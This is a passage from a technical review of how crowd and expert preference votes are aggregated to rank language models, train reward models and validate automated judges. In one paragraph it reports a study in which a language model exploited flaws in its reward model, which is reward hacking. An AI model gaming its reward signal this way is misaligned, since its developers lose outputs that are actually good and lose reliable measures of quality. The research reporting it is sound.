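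Suppose most raters agree on which output is better for every item. Gita reads every item, agrees with the majority on 70 percent of them, and firmly prefers the other output on the rest. Hugo shares the majority view but reads only 40 percent of the items and tosses a coin on the rest, so Hugo's votes also match the majority on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of items. MACE therefore gives both of them a competence of 0.4. A vote from either one multiplies the odds of the label they chose by 2.3, compared with 19 for a rater with a competence of 0.9.

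This equal treatment is right if a researcher only wants to know which output most people prefer, because Gita's vote is no better evidence of that than Hugo's. It becomes a problem when the researcher treats the score as a measure of effort or skill. A researcher who follows the rule of thumb that a competence below 0.5 may indicate a spammer would flag both of them. If a fifth of the rater pool shares Gita's taste, excluding everyone below 0.5 would turn an 80 to 20 split on the contested items into a unanimous vote.

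The votes don't show that the dominant view is correct. MACE has to assume that raters are better than chance on average, which is reasonable when they judge facts but has no clear meaning when they judge poems.

### The case for weighting

Treating every vote as a sincere opinion also distorts the result, because random votes reflect nobody's opinion but make a clear preference look more contested than it is. If 80 percent of people prefer an output and 30 percent of the votes are coin tosses, the output's share of the vote falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71 percent.

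Some criteria have better and worse answers. If a prompt asks for three bullet points and one output has five, a rater who says the longer list follows the instructions better has made a mistake. A rater who calls an output accurate when it gives the wrong date for a battle has also made a mistake. On criteria like these, a low competence score is fair evidence of poor work, as long as most raters don't make the same mistake.

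If raters vote separately on truthfulness and overall preference, as in MultiPref, an organiser can estimate each rater's competence on both. A rater who scores high on truthfulness and low on preference is probably a careful reader with unusual taste.

### Telling Gita from Hugo

Alpha can't separate noise from taste, but several other checks can. In the example, they would give these results:

| | Gita | Hugo |
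|---|---|---|
| Matches the dominant view | 70% | 70% |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 100% | 70% |
| Matches another rater of the same kind | 100% | 58% |
| Passes a check that states which answer to pick | 100% | 70% |

The figure for Hugo's repeated votes assumes that Hugo skips the same items both times. If Hugo skips different ones, it is 58 percent.

The easiest check is to compare low scorers with each other, because it needs no new votes. Under MACE, two raters with a competence of 0.4 should match on (1 + 0.4 × 0.4)/2 = 58 percent of items. On 50 shared items, two such raters would usually match on between 44 and 72 percent, so a pair that matches on 95 percent is not guessing. This check can't identify a rater whose taste nobody else in the pool shares.

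Control items work only if taste can't affect the answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations about vaccines and other local issues. To test whether people understood the task, they used questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 pilot raters had agreed. The failure rate in the main experiment was 11.6 percent, but 7 to 13 percent of the pilot raters had disagreed with the consensus on these questions, so people as careful as the pilot raters would have failed about as often.

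*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) avoids this problem. Three of every 30 posts included an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of these checks. This method can't penalise an unusual opinion, but with two possible answers, it would exclude someone who clicks at random only half the time.

Response times help to identify the most careless raters. A rater with a minority opinion needs as long as anyone else to read two outputs, so a vote cast two seconds after two long texts appear is unlikely to be a considered minority opinion. A slow vote is weak evidence of care, because the rater may have left the page open.

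An organiser can also check whether a whole pool of raters is responding to the texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers labelled ten texts on which language models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The crowdworkers' Gini impurity, roughly the chance that two votes on the same text differ, was 14 percentage points higher on the texts that had divided the models. Random clicking would have produced similar splits on both sets. But the crowdworkers agreed with the study's other human coders less than the language models did, so their votes probably reflected both real ambiguity and carelessness.

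### A true label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE so that different groups of raters can have different true labels. A rater who isn't guessing reports their own group's true label, and the rest of the model is the same.

If Gita's group is known and its members vote alike, their competences will be close to 1. Hugo's will stay near 0.4, because his guesses don't consistently match any group's label.

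As Ivey and colleagues describe the model, the groups share no parameters, so fitting it is equivalent to running MACE separately on each group's votes. An analyst with group labels could do much the same with existing MACE software. The drawback is that the majority's votes contribute nothing to the estimates for a small group. If a group has no votes on an item, NUTMEG can optionally fill in its label from items on which the other groups had the same labels.

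To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, judging 500 items. Each item had two possible labels and received five votes. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters guessed. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competences, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE and four other methods, including majority voting, recovered the minority's labels less well as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of these labels, though it overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare.

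Recovering a minority's labels takes more votes per item when the minority is smaller. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30 percent of raters, five votes per item were enough to recover 92 percent of its labels. When it made up 10 percent, 15 votes per item fell just short of that accuracy. Both cases average 1.5 minority votes per item, so the number of minority votes seems to matter more than the total. For comparison, giving the minority the majority's labels would be right on about 80 percent of items.

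In the simulations, everyone in a group has the same opinion, as the model assumes. Ivey and colleagues also used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping people by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers to predict each group's votes and tested them on the votes of new raters. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted these votes better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw votes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

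When they read the offensive examples, they found disagreements that demographic groups may not explain. For example, an encouraging remark that contained vulgar language offended some raters but not others. People who prefer short answers may be just as scattered across ages and genders. If so, NUTMEG with demographic groups would still treat them as guessers.

### Grouping raters by their votes

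Analysts can instead form groups from the votes themselves. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters and used k-means clustering to group raters who agreed with each other. They then combined the votes within each cluster and trained a classifier to predict every cluster's label. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, this divided 11 raters into clusters of three, three and five.

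The method doesn't remove careless votes, because k-means assigns every rater to a cluster, even those who agree with nobody. The number of clusters depends on the smallest number of votes per item, not on how many distinct opinions there are. Ivey and colleagues suggest using the clusters as groups in NUTMEG, which would then estimate competence within each one, but they haven't tested this.

Belay and colleagues tested their approach on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. On hate speech, the best version had an average F1 of 73.9 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for a classifier trained on majority votes. However, they scored every method against majority-vote labels, so the results don't show whether any method preserved minority opinions.

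Part of the gain also comes from baselines that hardly learned anything. On the Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, the majority-vote classifiers scored 23.5 and 26.5, about what a classifier would score if it gave every post the most common label.

### Predicting each rater's vote

A per-rater model predicts how each rater would vote. In the usual design, one network takes the text as input and has a separate output for each rater. Training on an item corrects only the outputs for the raters who voted on it. The network can then predict Gita's vote on a new item from Gita's votes on similar ones, which MACE can't do because it doesn't use the texts.

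Training a separate model for each rater requires many votes from each person. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one rater cast 46 percent of the votes and another cast 4 percent. Belay and colleagues could compare the two approaches on 15 datasets, and combining one model per cluster beat combining one model per rater on 11 of them. Per-rater models also learn from careless votes as readily as from sincere ones. If a rater's votes are hard to predict, they may be random, or the network may be missing something the rater cares about.

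These experiments all used labels for single texts. To predict preferences between outputs, a per-rater model would have to learn what someone likes from the differences between two texts. With about 200 votes per person, as in MultiPref, it could probably learn only broad tastes, such as a preference for short answers.

### Keeping the vote shares

A simpler way to preserve disagreement is to train on the share of votes for each answer. The usual loss for one item is −Σ p(c) ln q(c), where p(c) is the share of raters who chose answer c and q(c) is the probability the model gives it. If raters split 60 to 40, this loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60 to 40. Training only on the majority's answer would push the predicted probability of that answer towards 100 percent.

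*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on vote distributions with ones trained on majority labels or on each rater separately. The tasks were detecting hate speech, abusive language, irony and an article's stance. The distribution-trained classifiers matched the human vote distributions best on all four tasks, as expected, since they were trained to do so. The improvement was large for hate speech but small for abusive language.

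They also had the highest F1 in seven of eight comparisons, although F1 was measured against majority labels. The biggest gain was on hate speech, where one classifier's F1 rose from 0.48, the score for never predicting hate speech, to 0.71. Vote shares probably helped because they keep a single vote for "hate speech" that two raters outvoted. Preference votes coded by randomly assigned side have no rare label, so they may not benefit in the same way.

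Vote shares include guesses as well as sincere opinions. If control items suggest that a fraction g of the votes are 50/50 guesses, an analyst can estimate the share among sincere votes as (s − g/2)/(1 − g), where s is the observed share. In the earlier example this gives (0.71 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.8, the correct figure. This correction moves the result towards the majority's view only as far as the guesses had moved it away, whereas competence weighting moves it further. It assumes that people guess as often on real items as on controls.

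### Voting as a collective choice

Some researchers do not treat disagreement as an error to correct. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, which studies how a group with conflicting preferences can reach a joint decision. They see such decisions arising at several stages of building an AI system, including choosing the data, labelling it and choosing the training objective. Social choice theorists also study "epistemic voting", in which votes are evidence about a correct answer. MACE treats labels as this kind of evidence, but a vote between two goldfish poems is closer to a joint decision among people with different preferences, such as where to eat.

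The two views lead to different rules. Social choice theorists often require anonymity, meaning that the result shouldn't change if two voters swap ballots. Majority voting satisfies this on every item, but competence weighting doesn't, because swapping Gita's vote with that of a rater who scores 0.9 can change the winner.

If a vote is treated as a collective choice, someone still has to decide how much each person's vote should count. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and argue that people should decide those weights democratically. They also point out that the people with a stake in the labels often don't cast the votes. An organiser might therefore give patients' votes more weight when comparing medical explanations, because the explanations are for them, not because they agree with each other.

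Majority voting isn't necessarily fair to minorities either. If Gita's group makes up a fifth of the pool and every item has many votes, it will lose on nearly all contested items. Vote shares would at least record its preferences. An organiser could still remove random clicks, since they don't express anyone's preference.

### Raters who copy the same model

A high competence score can be as misleading as a low one. Suppose five people judge which output is more accurate. Three read carefully and are each right 80 percent of the time, which is a competence of 0.6. The other two paste every item into the same language model and submit its answer, which is right 70 percent of the time.

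The copiers always match each other, as did the two raters who always chose the longer output, so MACE gives the copiers competences near 1 and the careful raters only about 0.24. It then returns the language model's answer on every item and is right 70 percent of the time. A majority vote of the same five raters would be right 85 percent of the time.

The copiers would also pass the checks that show Gita isn't guessing, because they agree with each other, usually give the same answer when asked again, and can answer correctly when a question states which answer to pick.

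Nobody knows how many preference votes come from language models, but there is evidence that crowdworkers use them for writing. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. A vote has no style, so copied votes are harder to spot. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

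Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and many had tried to prevent it with warnings, attention checks or a block on copying and pasting. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who selected and copied text. None of these measures can stop someone from photographing the screen.

Schroeder and colleagues measured what happens when raters openly see the same suggestions. In their main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes, either without help or with labels suggested by GPT-4. Of GPT-4's suggested labels, 40 percent were chosen by at least three of the five raters when they worked without help, and 81 to 87 percent when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the page displayed them. The share chosen by all five rose from 8 to 38 percent when the suggestions were already highlighted.

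The raters didn't work faster with suggestions, so their response times would not have revealed the influence. The suggestions also changed the findings. The number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data", as a reason for people's vaccine decisions, rose from 4 to 19. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed.

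### Detecting copied votes

If organisers suspect that raters are copying from a language model, they can collect a model's answers themselves and look for agreement between raters that those answers don't explain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed a score based on this idea in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The score is how often a rater matches another person on the same item, minus how often their votes match on two different items for which the model gave the same answer.

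In the five-rater example, the copiers always agree with each other, whether they rate the same item or different items with the same model answer, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful raters agree 68 percent of the time when they rate the same item and about 53 percent of the time when they rate different items with the same model answer, so their score is 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15. The score therefore ranks the careful raters above the copiers, while MACE ranks the copiers higher.

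Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on the MultiPref votes. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, voted at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 percent of the pool. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that an original rater scores higher than a cheater. An AUC of 0.5 means the score separates them no better than chance.

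| Score | Average AUC | AUC exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement beyond the language model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In some trials, Dawid and Skene's model scored the cheaters above the original raters. But it often did better than the new score when all the cheaters were random or biased, so the choice depends on which kind of cheating the organiser expects. All three methods may perform somewhat better than the table shows, because some of the original raters may have been careless too.

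The new score works best when the organiser uses the same language model as the cheaters. With a different model, some of the agreement that comes from copying remains in the score. The score also can't distinguish a rater whose taste nobody else shares from a cheater, because neither agrees with other raters beyond what the language model's answers explain.

### Models that allow shared errors

Other methods model the votes in a way that allows for raters making the same mistakes. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, let raters' reliability vary between hidden types of item that share a true label. For example, many raters might miss the error in fluent but false outputs and do well on the rest. On 17 real datasets, their model had the highest average accuracy of the ten methods they compared.

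*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses an Ising model, which gives each pair of raters a number for how strongly they tend to vote together beyond what the true label explains. If these numbers are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for overlap between raters. If they differ between labels, the rule also has to consider which pairs voted together.

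They tested the model on six language models acting as judges:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, links differ by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The gains are larger than most of those competence weighting achieved over majority voting in the earlier tests, though on the toxicity task the "correct" answer was itself a majority vote of human raters. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, the error rate of a rule that assumes independence stays the same however many judges vote, even if each one is better than chance.

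The method would be harder to use with a crowd. Six judges form 15 pairs, and each judge can vote on every item. The roughly 200 raters in MultiPref form nearly 20,000 pairs, and most pairs rated few of the same items. Two people may also vote alike because they have the same taste, and an analyst who discounts their agreement would count two sincere opinions as little more than one.

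## How does the choice of raters and aggregation affect rankings, training data and automated judges?

Many rankings of language models rely on win rates, and careless votes pull every win rate towards 50 percent. Suppose model A writes the better output on a share w of prompts, and each rater has competence θ and otherwise tosses a coin. A rater then reports the better output with probability (1 + θ)/2, so A's observed win rate is

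w(1 + θ)/2 + (1 − w)(1 − θ)/2 = 0.5 + θ(w − 0.5).

An alpha of 0.5 with balanced labels corresponds to a θ of 0.707. At that θ, a true win rate of 70 percent gives an observed win rate of 64.1 percent. If three people judge each prompt and the analyst uses the majority vote, the panel's competence is (3θ − θ³)/2 = 0.884, and the observed win rate rises to 67.7 percent.

An analyst who knows θ can undo the shrinkage by dividing the distance from 50 percent by θ, but this makes sense only if each prompt has a true winner. If A gets 64.1 percent of the votes because that share of people prefer its outputs, the figure needs no correction.

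Random errors shrink the gaps between models but preserve the models' order, provided the same mix of raters judges every model. If the mix differs, a weaker model can rank higher. Suppose two models face the same opponent. The first truly wins 70 percent of the time, but its raters have a competence of 0.4, so it appears to win 58 percent. The second truly wins 62 percent, but its raters have a competence of 0.9, so it appears to win 60.8 percent and ranks above the first. This could happen on a public site if its audience changes between the launch of one model and the next.

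Errors that raters share can change a ranking even when every rater judges every model. Suppose A writes the better output on 55 percent of prompts, but B writes the longer one on 80 percent. On 30 percent of prompts, the difference in quality is hard to see and every rater picks the longer output. A then wins 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 44.5 percent of the votes and ranks below B. More votes per prompt wouldn't help, because every rater makes the same mistake.

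Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found a reversal of this kind. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, some of them short, some with language mistakes and some with factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Crowdworkers judged 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

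| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

According to these ratings, crowdworkers would choose the long false answer over the short correct one 58 percent of the time, and experts 31 percent of the time. The crowd's ratings of all twelve versions spanned 170 points, compared with 330 for the experts, as one would expect if the crowd also made more random errors. The individual expert ratings are rough, though, because each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons.

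### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Jha tested how much the rater pool matters in MultiPref. To avoid relying on a tie-breaking rule, Jha focused on the 2,885 items on which the two experts gave the same label as each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the items, and on 14.4 percent one pool chose a winner and the other a tie. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts differed on 30.5 percent of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent.

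Some of these differences would occur even if both pairs of raters came from the same pool. Suppose all raters make independent errors and always pick a winner. At an alpha of 0.5, two pairs that are each unanimous would choose opposite winners 5.6 percent of the time. At 0.27, the weighted kappa Zhang and colleagues calculated for MultiPref, they would do so about 17 percent of the time. MultiPref allows ties, so the comparison is inexact, but a reversal rate of 9.2 percent doesn't prove on its own that experts and crowdworkers have different standards.

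Despite these differences, the six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels in both datasets. A reversal on one item raises one model's win rate and lowers another's, and over thousands of items most of these changes cancel out. In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

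Such shifts are more likely to change a ranking when the models are close. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so neighbouring models g points apart swap places with probability Φ(−g/2.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of swapping, but did not swap.

Jha used the same reasoning to estimate the chance that models would swap places on a longer leaderboard. If ten models were evenly spaced over the range that the six now cover, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair would have about a 0.195 chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is (1 − 0.195)⁹ = 0.14, so the chance of at least one swap is 0.86. For 20 models, it is 0.9997.

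These estimates assume that the shifts follow a normal distribution, are independent across models and would be as large for other models as for these six. Jha supports them mainly by showing that the formula gives 28.1 percent for six evenly spaced models, while resampling the real items changed the ranking 28.2 percent of the time. But the real models aren't evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the formula gives about 61 percent. The close match is therefore partly a coincidence, and 0.86 is only a rough guide. The direction is more certain, because adding models to the same range puts them closer together. Jha also points out that models on real leaderboards tend to cluster, which makes swaps more likely. However, a swap between two models less than a point apart is of little help to users choosing between them.

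The choice of tie-breaking rule had a larger effect than the choice of pool. Jha applied four rules to all 10,461 items. Each ranks the three labels, or calls every split a tie, to decide what happens when a pool's two votes differ:

| Rule for a split pool | Different label | Opposite winners | Models that change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
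| Prefer first output, then second, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer second output, then tie, then first | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer first output, then tie, then second | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Under the third rule, a single vote for the first output makes it the pool's winner. If the other pool votes unanimously for the second output, the item counts as a reversal, even though three of the four raters agreed. Counting split votes as ties hides most reversals. Jha attributes the large change in ranking in the last row to the surplus of votes for the second output in MultiPref, since the mirror-image rule left the ranking unchanged. An analyst with two votes per pool should therefore try several rules before attributing a change in ranking to the raters.

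### Reward models trained on different labels

Differences between raters that cancel out in a ranking can still affect a reward model trained on their labels. Suppose crowd workers and experts choose opposite winners on 92 of 1,000 pairs, and half of these reversals favour each model. The models' win rates are the same with either group, but a reward model trained on the crowd's labels will learn from all 92 pairs to give a higher reward to the output that the experts rejected. Jha argues that this makes reward models more sensitive than rankings to the choice of raters, but did not train any to test this.

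Random disagreement does less harm. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most reward modelling assumes that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If 70 percent of people prefer one output to another, a reward model trained on such votes should therefore give it a 70 percent chance of winning, which means a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A single vote can be misleading, but the model can still learn the right proportion from many similar pairs.

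Training a reward model on majority labels increases the reward difference it learns between two outputs. If 70 percent of people prefer one output, the majority of three people drawn at random will prefer it 78.4 percent of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, this raises the reward difference from 0.85 to 1.29, and the difference keeps growing with more raters. This is useful if the 30 percent who disagreed were wrong about a fact. If they had different tastes, the reward model learns to treat a moderate preference as a strong one.

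Zhang and colleagues found this effect when they trained reward models on either the majority labels or every individual vote and tested them on 500 held-out items. On MultiPref items where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured output an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on all votes. It was more decisive too on items that most raters had called a tie (0.66 against 0.58). The gaps were smaller on HelpSteer2. Training on all votes didn't solve the problem, because both models were about as decisive on items that divided the raters as on items where they agreed.

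Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority labels with vote shares. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have an intended winner, and on PPE-P, which uses real people's preferences. A lower Brier score means better probabilities:

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority labels |
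|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Neither kind of label was consistently more accurate. Vote shares gave better probabilities in three of the four tests, with the largest difference on real preferences. The exception was the model trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench, where predicting a winner confidently does little harm because most pairs have a clear one.

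The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model. With majority labels, the quality of its outputs soon fell because it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Training with vote shares was more stable. However, a larger reward model measured the quality, so people might have judged the outputs differently.

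Vote shares are rough estimates when an item has only a few votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared training a network on vote shares with training it on one of the original votes at a time, which gives the same target on average. On a set of labelled photos, single votes worked better when each photo had few votes, and the two methods worked equally well when the full distribution was available. If the result carries over to preferences, a developer with two to four votes per pair might do better to train on the votes one by one than to average them. These experiments compare ways of combining votes from the same people, so they don't show how a reward model would change if experts replaced crowdworkers.

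### What agreement with people says about a judge

A judge that always gives the true label would still disagree with many human votes. If two raters agree 75 percent of the time and differ only because each makes independent errors, each is right 85.4 percent of the time, so the judge matches a single rater on only 85.4 percent of items. The same answers match the majority vote of three such raters on 94.2 percent of items.

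Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with majority labels to the agreement between individual people. This comparison favours the judge, which can score higher than the raters without being more accurate. If a judge and three raters are each right 85.4 percent of the time, the judge matches the raters' majority on 81 percent of items, while two raters agree with each other on only 75 percent.

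An automated judge that matches individual votes more often than human raters match each other may only be reproducing the most common preference. In the earlier example of two camps, two raters agree 75 percent of the time, but a program that always picks the longer output matches 85.4 percent of the votes.

In the persuasion study by Bamberger and colleagues, the automated judge agreed with the human majority on 72 percent of the argument pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 56 percent. It is fairer to compare the judge's figure with the average share of raters who sided with the majority, which was 65 percent. With only 50 pairs, the judge's figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the judge may be no better than a typical rater.

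Bamberger and colleagues also compared the judge with one participant at a time. The judge matched or exceeded that person's agreement with the others in 84.1 percent of cases, including those where both made the same choice. A typical participant in the judge's place would score about 77 percent, so the judge's lead is only about 7 percentage points.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests human raters and automated judges in the same way. In one dataset, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Alpha was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between the judge and the students' median rating, so the judge seemed to do better than the students. But when He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, alpha was 0.40. The judge's shortfall on this small dataset was within the margin of error. In two larger datasets,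 on summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, the judges were significantly below the human benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the older judges.

Automated judges can also seem superhuman on the items that divide people most. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently for content coverage, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 above the human benchmark. He and colleagues then used two raters to select contested summaries and put the third in the judge's place. The third rater's lead was similar, at 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look unreliable compared with anyone whose scores weren't used in the selection.

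Measured agreement between people and language models can rise when either group's labels are combined by majority. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three human coders and 13 language models classified political texts. Comparing the models with the human majority instead of with each person raised alpha by 0.08 on average. Comparing individual people with the majority of the models instead of with each model raised it by 0.07. With balanced labels and independent errors, the human majority should have added about 0.12, so the coders may have shared some errors or readings. A judge's score against single votes therefore can't be compared directly with another judge's score against majorities.

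Low agreement with people isn't proof of poor judgement either. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models sort teachers' messages to an AI system into 72 overlapping categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.52 between two people's choices and 0.30 between a person's and a model's. An education researcher then compared the human and model answers without knowing who had produced them. When this expert had a preference, it was for the human answer in 51.5 percent of cases and the model's in the rest. The three people had practised together beforehand, so they may have agreed partly because they had adopted the same conventions. However, only one expert compared the answers, and another might have preferred the human conventions.

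### Which people a judge agrees with

Jha tested three openly available models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, as judges on MultiPref. On items where a judge gave the same answer after Jha swapped the order of the outputs, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On all items, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were within the margin of error.

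One possible explanation is that the experts' labels contain more random errors, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha first favoured an explanation based on noise, but dropped it because it implied that the most consistent judges would lean furthest towards the crowd, and they leaned least. Alternatively, the developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without information about the training data.

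Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. The largest judge, a Qwen model, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's ratings did.

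Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't guessing. But their ratings depended mainly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, and nobody knows why. The experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating, which may have made their scores more similar, but this doesn't explain what the crowdworkers were responding to.

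Both groups were consistent enough to pass an ordinary reliability check. A researcher who had hired only the crowdworkers would therefore have concluded that the judge was almost useless, without any warning from their level of agreement, while one who had hired only the experts would have concluded that it was fairly good. Narayanan suggests also checking how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the systems. This share was 18 to 34 percent for the experts, depending on which quality they were rating, and about 1 percent for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce.

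## How many votes does each comparison need?

Labelling each item reliably needs several votes per item, but a researcher who only wants a model's average win rate usually learns more from single votes on more items. The low alphas common on subjective criteria measure the reliability of single votes, and a label that combines several votes can be much more reliable.

### The reliability of an average

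The Spearman-Brown formula, from 1910, predicts how reliability improves when an analyst averages several votes. If a single vote has reliability ρ, the average of k votes has reliability

ρ_k = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is the correlation between two individual raters, the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k people should be roughly kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For votes on two outputs, the average is the vote share, and alpha can serve as ρ if the labels are balanced and the sample is large. At an alpha of 0.5, three votes give 3 × 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

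The table also shows how often the majority is right, assuming that every item has a true label and that equally competent raters make independent errors. The lower alpha is the one Bamberger and colleagues found for persuasiveness.

| Votes per item | Alpha 0.5: reliability of the average | Alpha 0.5: majority correct | Alpha 0.118: reliability of the average | Alpha 0.118: majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
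| 1 | 0.50 | 85.4% | 0.12 | 67.2% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 94.2% | 0.29 | 74.7% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 97.5% | 0.40 | 79.8% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 99.5% | 0.55 | 86.3% |

Bamberger and colleagues had about 58 votes per pair, which gives their vote shares a reliability of about 0.89. Their data are therefore good evidence of how opinion divided on each pair, even though any two participants agreed very little.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by twice repeating a study in which people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs from 1 to 10. Each time, they collected 13 ratings per pair. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula closely predicted the reliability of larger panels from only two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both figures because the lower one describes the labelling process and the higher one the data that people go on to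 use.

Solved for k, the number of votes needed to reach a target reliability R, the formula becomes k = R(1 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − R)). With alpha as ρ, a reliability of 0.8 takes four votes when alpha is 0.5 and 30 when it is 0.118.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, used this rule to plan its ratings, aiming for a reliability of 0.75. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the best estimate of ρ for creativity implied about seven ratings per drawing. The researchers planned for the lower end of the estimate's margin of error instead and collected 12, which was sensible because a pilot that small can easily overstate agreement.

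### The reliability of a majority label

The Spearman-Brown formula applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, and alpha alone doesn't determine how reliable a majority vote is. In the earlier example of two panels of five with an alpha of 0.5, alpha between the panels' majority labels would be 0.90 if raters made independent errors, but only 0.50 if they agreed on half the items and tossed coins on the rest. The average of five votes has a reliability of 0.83 in both cases.

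The accuracies in the table are also too high if raters share errors, which extra votes can't correct.

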